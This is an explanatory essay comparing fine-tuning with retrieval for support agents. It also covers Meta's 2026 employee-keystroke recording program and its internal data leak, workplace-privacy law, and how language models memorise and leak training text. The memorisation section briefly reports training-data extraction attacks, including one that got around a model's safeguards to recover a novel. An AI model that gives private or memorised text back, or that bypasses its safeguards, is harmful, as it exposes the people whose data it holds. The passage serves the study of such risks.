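Fine-tuning's lead over retrieval is small enough to be due to chance, but the combination's lead over retrieval alone probably isn't. Retrieval alone produced the fewest useful reviews of the three methods, yet it ranked first on BLEU-4, an automatic score. On one collection it scored 12.3, compared with 8.8 for fine-tuning and 9.1 for the combination.

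A study of a university help desk favours fine-tuning more strongly. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 11,244 question-and-answer pairs from tickets at Purdue University's computing center. They also built a system that retrieved five of those pairs for each new question. On 400 new questions, two AI judges gave the fine-tuned model an average of 3.20 out of 5 for correctness and the retrieval system 2.86. The fine-tuned model's answers were also much closer in wording and meaning to what staff had written. They were shorter, at 76 words compared with the retrieval system's 184, and the judges found them less complete.

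The base models differed here too, but this time the retrieval system used the newer one, Llama 3.1. Barezi and colleagues also removed test questions that nearly repeated a training question. This stops a system from scoring well by copying, but real help desks get the same questions all the time, and retrieval should do best on those.

Combining methods didn't help at Purdue. The full system merged the fine-tuned model's answer with one based on a search of the center's user guides, and its correctness score fell to 2.66. The merged answer followed the guides 78% of the time, even though the fine-tuned model was often right. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 3.41, but the researchers found no automatic selection method that beat the fine-tuned model alone.

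Other coding studies also give mixed results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), prompting with two retrieved examples beat a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash at finding security flaws, by 61.5 to 59.3 on a 100-point scale. CodeBERT, a much smaller fine-tuned model, did best. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that retrieved examples improved models that were already fine-tuned. In systems that combine retrieval and fine-tuning, engineers can train the retrieval encoder as well as the model that answers. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that training the two separately or together produced roughly equal gains but required very different amounts of computing.

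Llama 3 and the models in Meng and colleagues' study are small, with about 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may need less training, since it can follow an instruction such as "answer in under 80 words".

### What each method is good at learning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fine-tuning for style and format, and retrieval for knowledge that changes often or needs a citation. The paper does not test this advice, but two of the experiments give it some support.

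When Zhang and colleagues gave 20 random incidents to GPT-4, its scores rose by 6%, compared with 50% for similar incidents. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information those incidents contained about the fault. In code review, Meng and colleagues found nearly the opposite. One random review raised Llama 3.1's BLEU-4 score from 5.8 to 11.3, and the most similar review raised it only slightly more, to 12.3. Most of the gain came from showing the model what a review looks like, which training can teach because it stays the same from case to case.

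Training can also teach an agent procedures that don't apply to it. Purdue's staff often wrote replies such as "I've added you to the standby queue". A model trained on these would claim to have granted access that it can't grant. Barezi and colleagues had another model rewrite such replies as advice on how to request the change, then deleted 632 pairs in which the answer still claimed an action or described a temporary outage.

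Rare cases are difficult for both methods. One ticket about a wedding present among 10,000 has little effect on the loss, so fine-tuning may hardly change how the model handles the next such ticket. Retrieval can use a single old ticket if it finds it. But when a wedding guest writes about a broken vase, the nearest tickets will probably be about other broken vases, especially if the shortened records leave out the wedding. Some cases have no precedent, including 11% of the incidents that Zhang and colleagues studied. Another 19% had a very similar predecessor.

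### Changing or deleting one ticket

Retrieval is much easier to update. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a chat system for finding live events. The system uses retrieval partly because the researchers could refresh the list of events without retraining. At the refund desk, a new ticket could be available to the agent within minutes. But the program can still choose an outdated ticket, and Zhang and colleagues' system didn't take the age of incidents into account.

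Suppose a customer asks the desk to delete her ticket about the broken lamp. If the desk uses retrieval, it has to delete the ticket, its shortened version, its vector and any saved answers that quote it. After that, no search can find the ticket.

Fine-tuning mixes the ticket's effect on the parameters with the effects of thousands of others, so nobody can subtract it. The reliable method is to retrain the original model without that ticket. LoRA makes this easier, because engineers can discard B and A and keep W. Barezi and colleagues trained their model on a single graphics processor, so a desk with a similar model could collect deletion requests and retrain once a month. It could also divide its tickets into ten groups and train a separate correction on each. Deleting a ticket would then mean retraining only its group's correction, but each correction would have learned from only a tenth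 of the tickets.

Engineers can instead train a model to stop producing a particular text. This is quicker, but it doesn't prove that no trace of the text remains in the model, since a differently worded question might still elicit it.

Models memorise some of what they train on. During the third pass through Purdue's tickets, the model's predictions improved on the training answers but got worse on new ones. The researchers took this as a sign of memorisation and used the version from the end of the second pass. They had already replaced 4,557 usernames, names and other personal details with placeholders, but they warn that some names may remain, which is one reason they have not released the model.

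### Who may see the answer

Suppose the desk keeps notes on suspected fraud that only Marta and the manager may open. A new colleague asks the agent why a certain customer's refund is taking so long. Retrieval software can check the colleague's permissions and leave the fraud notes out of the search, so the model never receives them. The check has to use the colleague's permissions because the agent itself may be able to open everything. It also has to happen before the text reaches the model, because a model told to keep the notes secret may still reveal something from them.

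A fine-tuned model has the same parameters for everyone who uses it, so a model trained on the fraud notes might reveal them to the new colleague or to a customer. The desk could train only on tickets that every user may read, or train one correction for Marta and the manager and another for everybody else. Training separate corrections is manageable for two groups of readers but not for hundreds.

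Purdue had an extreme version of this problem, because its users are not allowed to read any of one another's tickets, yet the assistant answers them using what it learned from those tickets. Purdue therefore had to mask personal details before training, and would have had to do the same for retrieval.

### Cost and tracing an answer

Fine-tuning takes more computing at the start, and retrieval takes more per answer because the input is longer. Zhang and colleagues needed 16 graphics processors to fine-tune GPT-3 and four to run it. For agents that carry out long tasks, retrieved records can be very long. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates that each full recording of an earlier task adds about 100,000 tokens of processing to a new one. Short, relevant excerpts at each step also improved results and required almost no extra computing.

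Retrieval costs the refund desk very little. If five old tickets add 2,000 tokens to each request and the supplier charges $3 per million tokens, retrieval costs 0.6 cents per request, or $6 a month for 1,000 requests. If fine-tuning cost $500 and made the old tickets unnecessary, it would take nearly seven years to pay for itself. At a million requests a month, it would take less than three days.

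With retrieval, a person can also check which records the model received. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, engineers could not reseat a network cable because a bug had filled in the wrong data about the equipment. GPT-4 gave this cause almost word for word as it appeared in one of the retrieved incidents. An engineer could open that incident and judge whether the two cases were alike. A fine-tuned model might produce the same sentence, but the engineer couldn't tell whether the model had taken it from an old incident or made it up.

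The list doesn't prove which record determined the answer. GPT-4's answer might come entirely from its training rather than from any of the 20 incidents. Someone could test whether a suspected incident influenced the answer by removing it from the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Where the refund desk's habits belong

Most of the desk's dozen habits belong in written rules. The $15 and $200 limits, the January deadline for Christmas presents, the gift card for wedding presents and the day's wait when a neighbour has signed each fit in one sentence. All twelve would take perhaps 400 tokens, less than one long ticket, so the agent can have them in its input every time and doesn't have to rely on a search to find the relevant past ticket.

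Some of the rules need ordinary software as well. The payment system can block refunds after four on a Friday, which is safer than relying on the model to apply the rule. An agent working on one ticket doesn't see the others, so a program can count how often a customer has written about an order, or how many times a product has come back broken in a week.

Retrieved cases suit habits that depend on judgement, such as deciding who counts as a long-standing customer. Five similar cases, with Marta's reasons, would help the agent more than a longer definition. Similar cases would also help more than a definition when the agent has to decide whether a courier's delivery photo shows the right doorstep.

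This leaves little for training to teach. It could teach the desk's tone, the usual order of its questions and probably the habit of never offering a discount first, but a strong model could learn these from an instruction and two sample replies. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a desk that has far more requests, or one that, like Purdue's, has to keep its tickets in-house and run a small model. With either method, the desk should first remove the word "goodwill" from the old tickets.

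Software can help draft the rules. Tran, Jaumard and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis*, had models turn a network company's support tickets into rules that link a fault and the affected product to a cause and a solution. They tried fine-tuning, retrieval and a combination of the two, and report that the combination was effective. At the refund desk, software could propose a rule that refunds for wedding presents go onto a gift card, and list the tickets that support it. Marta could correct the rule before the agent used it. If one of those customers later asked the desk to delete her ticket, the rule could stay unless her case was so unusual that the rule would identify her.

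## Meta's recording of employees: privacy and consent

People whose computer sessions become training data may not know they were recorded, or may know but be unable to refuse. Most US employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, could not refuse when the company began recording their sessions in April 2026. Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI (some reports say "Compatibility"). It stopped in June, after staff found that the whole company could access the collected data.

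### What Meta recorded

On April 21, an AI researcher at Meta posted a memo about new software for US employees' computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted the recordings because its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said Meta would use them only to train models, not to assess employees' performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content.

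The list included Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code, and the program covered contingent workers as well as full-time staff, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. A pop-up prompted each person to enable the software. In the most popular comment under the announcement, someone asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that nobody could do so on a work laptop. An employee who clicked on the pop-up therefore knew about the recording but had not necessarily agreed to it.

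Employees also asked about their health and financial information, because the software could observe them using Gmail. In messages published in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. He said the project had completed a privacy review.

In late May, Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling described an analysis of MCI that one employee had done and others had replicated. It found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave MCI access to the web addresses people visited, their code changes and anything they copied and pasted. It also found that MCI stored this material unencrypted. According to Reuters, a Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate". But Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee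 Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) reports that Meta did acknowledge that MCI could capture emails and chats that employees abroad sent to colleagues in the US.

Meta made some concessions in early June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. By then, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program. Later reports give totals above 1,600 and 1,800, probably because more people had signed.

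### How the data became visible to everyone

On Thursday, June 18, someone at Meta discovered that other employees could open the program's data. Engineers deployed a fix within four hours, but it didn't work, according to Outlook Business (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. On Monday, June 22, an engineer warned staff that the data was still exposed. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the notice covered 45,000 database tables, which contained prompts to AI systems, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data.

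Meta paused the program the same day. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that Meta told the magazine about the pause before telling its staff.

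In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that only a few people could reach the original data, but a researcher had put a processed version of it in the wrong place. Engineers routinely make such copies when they prepare recordings for training, and restrictions on the original database don't automatically apply to those copies.

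Some of his other statements are harder to reconcile with earlier accounts. He said employees had an "infinite pause", although the June memo limited each pause to 30 minutes. He also said Meta had widened the opt-outs because a model learns more from varied examples than from many similar ones, whereas in June Meta had presented the changes as a response to employees' concerns.

It isn't clear whether Meta trained any model on the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, relaying Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them for its latest models. Bosworth reportedly told a company meeting the same month that the recordings had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had tried the recordings on an experimental model. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data.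 The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in mid-September Meta had neither restarted the program nor explained how it had used the data. It described MCI as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned.

### Did Meta need its own employees?

Meta argued that agents can't learn to use a computer without real examples of people using one. In a recording that leaked in May, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to be recorded.

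Real examples help, but dropdown menus work the same way at Meta as elsewhere, so Meta could have paid people to demonstrate ordinary office software, as the AgentNet project did. A company needs recordings of its own staff mainly to learn its own local practice. The employee whose analysis Reuters reported wrote that the data could produce an AI that knows which dropdown to click and what to do next, instead of one that merely clicks it. Such an AI would be worth far more to Meta than one that served only the stated purpose, and its work would also be closer to her job.

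If variety matters more than volume, Meta had less reason to record nearly everyone. It could have started with a few hundred volunteers from different departments. Relying on volunteers would skew the data, since people with sensitive work would be less likely to come forward. But compulsory recording can skew it too, because employees can move sensitive conversations to where they aren't recorded.

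The leak weakened Meta's claim about safeguards. WIRED reports that Bosworth told staff the program had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. The promise not to use the recordings in appraisals is harder to check. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) reports that the employees sued in July, alleging that Meta used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose whom to dismiss. Even if that is true, the data may not have come from MCI, because Meta had monitored work computers for other purposes for years. But an employee using her computer can't tell which program is recording her or who will see the data.

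The employees also feared they were training their replacements, a concern that better security would not address. The week Reuters reported on the program, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth's memo described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. Meta's announcement offered neither payment nor a job guarantee, though an employee with this worry might accept the recording in return for either. The best customer-support workers might similarly want payment for the chats that trained their colleagues' assistant.

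The petition probably helped win the June concessions, but the leak stopped the recording of employees. In another leaked recording, Bosworth said the campaign had made the company worse. An employee who heard that might hesitate to sign the next petition or ask for an exemption.

### American law mostly requires notice

US employers can generally record what happens on their own computers. Meta's employees agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. But someone who agreed in 2019 probably expected the monitoring to be used for security, not to train an AI agent.

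A few states require employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring. Since May 2022, New York's Civil Rights Law has required employers to give new hires written notice, get their acknowledgment and post a notice where staff can see it. Connecticut requires written notice before monitoring begins. Delaware employers must either show a notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet access, or give one notice that the employee acknowledges. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026) also lists California, whose privacy act has since 2020 required larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and why.

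These notice rules don't let an employee refuse, and the penalties are small. In New York, an employer pays at most $500 for a first violation. If the refund desk were in New York, the shop could comply by having all six sign a form and pinning a copy to the wall, even if they all objected.

### European law asks whether recording is necessary

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires employers to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one such basis, but only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, in which national regulators agree on how to interpret the law, considers free consent unlikely for most uses of data at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing.

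The board's 2020 guidelines on consent describe an exception in which a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. Employees lose nothing by refusing, so the consent of those who agree can be valid. The refund desk could do the same by offering Marta an unrecorded computer with the same work and pay. A button that pauses recording for half an hour gives employees a weaker choice, because recording stays on by default and they have to remember to pause it.

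A company can instead rely on a legitimate interest. It must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for it, and check that the rights of the people concerned do not override it. Building a better agent would probably pass the first test. Recording nearly all employees' keystrokes to teach the agent to use dropdown menus would be hard to justify under the second, since paid demonstrators could provide the same data.

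The GDPR also lets companies use data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for. The desk collected the lamp customer's address to send her a lamp. Before training on her ticket, the shop would have to consider how closely training relates to that purpose, what she would expect, how training might affect her and what safeguards the shop has. Training an agent to answer refund requests is fairly close to the original purpose, but selling the ticket to an AI developer is not.

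In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training in some cases, but said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer who calls a model anonymous has to show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer used data unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that AI developers may rely on a legitimate interest and to give people an unconditional right to object.

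Employees in some countries also have a collective say in how they are monitored. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the employer then needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could demand that the company record only certain programs, or promise not to dismiss anyone on the basis of the recordings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the GDPR, so a works council can't waive employees' rights under it.

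Meta didn't install MCI in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy laws and worker protections. A compulsory program as broad as MCI would probably be unlawful there, though a narrow one with real alternatives might not be. An employee in Dublin could still appear in the recordings if she messaged a colleague whose computer had the software.

On October 27, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators against Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta. The complaints concern Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers who produce training data. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers, including by recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also alleges that four workers requested copies of their data and received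 no answer. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate and said it informs workers of its practices. Unlike Meta's employees, these freelancers had agreed to produce training data, but that doesn't settle whether they agreed to the tracking.

### People who only sent a message

Even if all six people at the refund desk agreed to be recorded, the recordings would include information about people who were never asked. They would show the lamp customer's address, her photo of her living room floor, and the name of the neighbour who signed for her last parcel. At Meta, a recording of an open inbox might include a message from an employee's sister about her divorce.

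The state rules on monitoring protect employees, but not the people who write to them. Under the GDPR, a company that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In its terms for recording screens, published in August, Outlier warns that images may contain private messages and information about other people, according to Centrum.cz. Workers who read the warning can close their inboxes before they start recording, but the people who write to them won't see the warning.

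Researchers have used such material for more than twenty years. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001, and in 2003 the federal energy regulator published a large collection of Enron employees' emails as part of an investigation. The version that most researchers use contains about half a million messages from some 150 people, mostly senior managers. The regulator did not need consent from them or from the friends and relatives who had written to them. William Cohen, the computer scientist who distributes this version, asks users to be sensitive to the privacy of the people in it, many of whom had nothing to do with Enron's wrongdoing.

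Cohen's version leaves out some messages at the request of affected employees, but people who had already downloaded an earlier version still have them. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI included Enron emails in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, so developers with no connection to Enron have also trained models on the emails.

A company that closes now may leave years of chats as well as emails, and an AI developer might pay for them. If the shop went bankrupt in the US after promising customers not to pass on their details, federal bankruptcy law would restrict the sale of those details. The restriction covers only information that people gave the shop when they bought something for personal use, not what employees said to each other. The shop's trustee might have to protect the lamp customer's address but could still have an argument for selling Marta's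 remarks about her colleagues. A company that closed without going through a bankruptcy court wouldn't face this restriction, and its employees would have no employer left to petition.

### How a model gives private text back

If training makes the tokens in a particular sentence probable enough, anyone who types the beginning of that sentence may get the rest, even if the model stores no readable copy of the ticket.

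The Enron emails provided an early demonstration. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, trained a small language model on them and recovered three real credit card or Social Security numbers from it. To measure how strongly a model has memorised such a secret, they list every possible value and rank them by the probability the model gives to each:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the real one)

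A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the real one first, its exposure is 29.9. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 19.9, and someone who tried the model's top thousand guesses would find it. A model that had learned nothing about the number would typically rank it near the middle, for an exposure of about 1.

Larger models can memorise text from ordinary web pages too. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, telephone numbers and online chat conversations from GPT-2, including some text that appeared in only one training document. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the extraction of nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the researchers got around its safeguards. A famous book is an extreme case, though,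 because many copies and quotations of it are online, and models memorise repeated text more readily.

Email replies in workplace archives often quote all the earlier messages in the thread, so a ten-message thread can contain the first message ten times. Fine-tuning may go through the archive several times, and with four passes the model trains on that first message 40 times. Removing the quoted copies before training is easy and reduces this to four.

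Getting a model to leak a particular person's details is harder than getting it to leak something. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) found that models trained on the Pile could reproduce email addresses from Enron when given the text that had preceded them, but were poor at connecting a name with its address. This offers some protection against strangers, but less against a former colleague, who may remember how the message began.

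### Redaction, averages and local processing

Redaction means masking names, addresses and numbers before training, as Purdue's help desk did. If the 4,557 details it replaced were 99% of the total, about 46 remained. A person can also be recognisable without these details. For example, everyone at the refund desk would know which customer ordered forty lamps for a hotel and returned thirty-nine.

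Keystroke logs are harder to redact than tickets. A log can contain every character of a password that the screen shows only as dots. It can also contain text that an employee deleted before sending, such as a rude sentence to a customer.

Aggregation keeps only totals or averages, such as the share of late requests that the desk paid. This hides most individual cases, but averages over small groups can still reveal information about one person. Suppose a report gives an average time per ticket of ten minutes for all six staff, counting each person equally. The next week Marta is away, and the average for the other five is nine minutes. If those five worked at the same speed in both weeks, Marta's average in the first week was 6 × 10 − 5 × 9 = 15 minutes.

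Engineers can apply a stricter form of this idea to training. In differential privacy, they limit how far any one ticket can change the model and add random noise. In its simplest version, this guarantees that

P(result with the ticket) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

for every possible result, and the same with the two reversed. At ε = 0.1, including a ticket can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A model with this guarantee can hardly reveal a customer's telephone number from a single ticket. It also can't learn much about wedding presents if only one ticket mentions them, because the method hides unusual cases whether they are private or useful. And a guarantee for each ticket doesn't protect Marta, whose habits appear in thousands.

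Processing the recordings on each employee's computer would have kept the raw sessions out of Meta's central databases, where one misplaced copy exposed many people. But if each computer trains a model and sends back its parameter changes, those changes can still contain memorised text. The employer also usually owns the computer and can change its software.

The refund desk could use a simpler form of local processing. A program on Marta's computer could review a week of her sessions and draft rules, such as the one about refunds above $200. Marta would read the draft, delete anything about a particular customer or colleague, and send only the rules she was willing to share. The shop would then delete the sessions. She could still object to teaching an agent her job, but she would know exactly what she was sharing.
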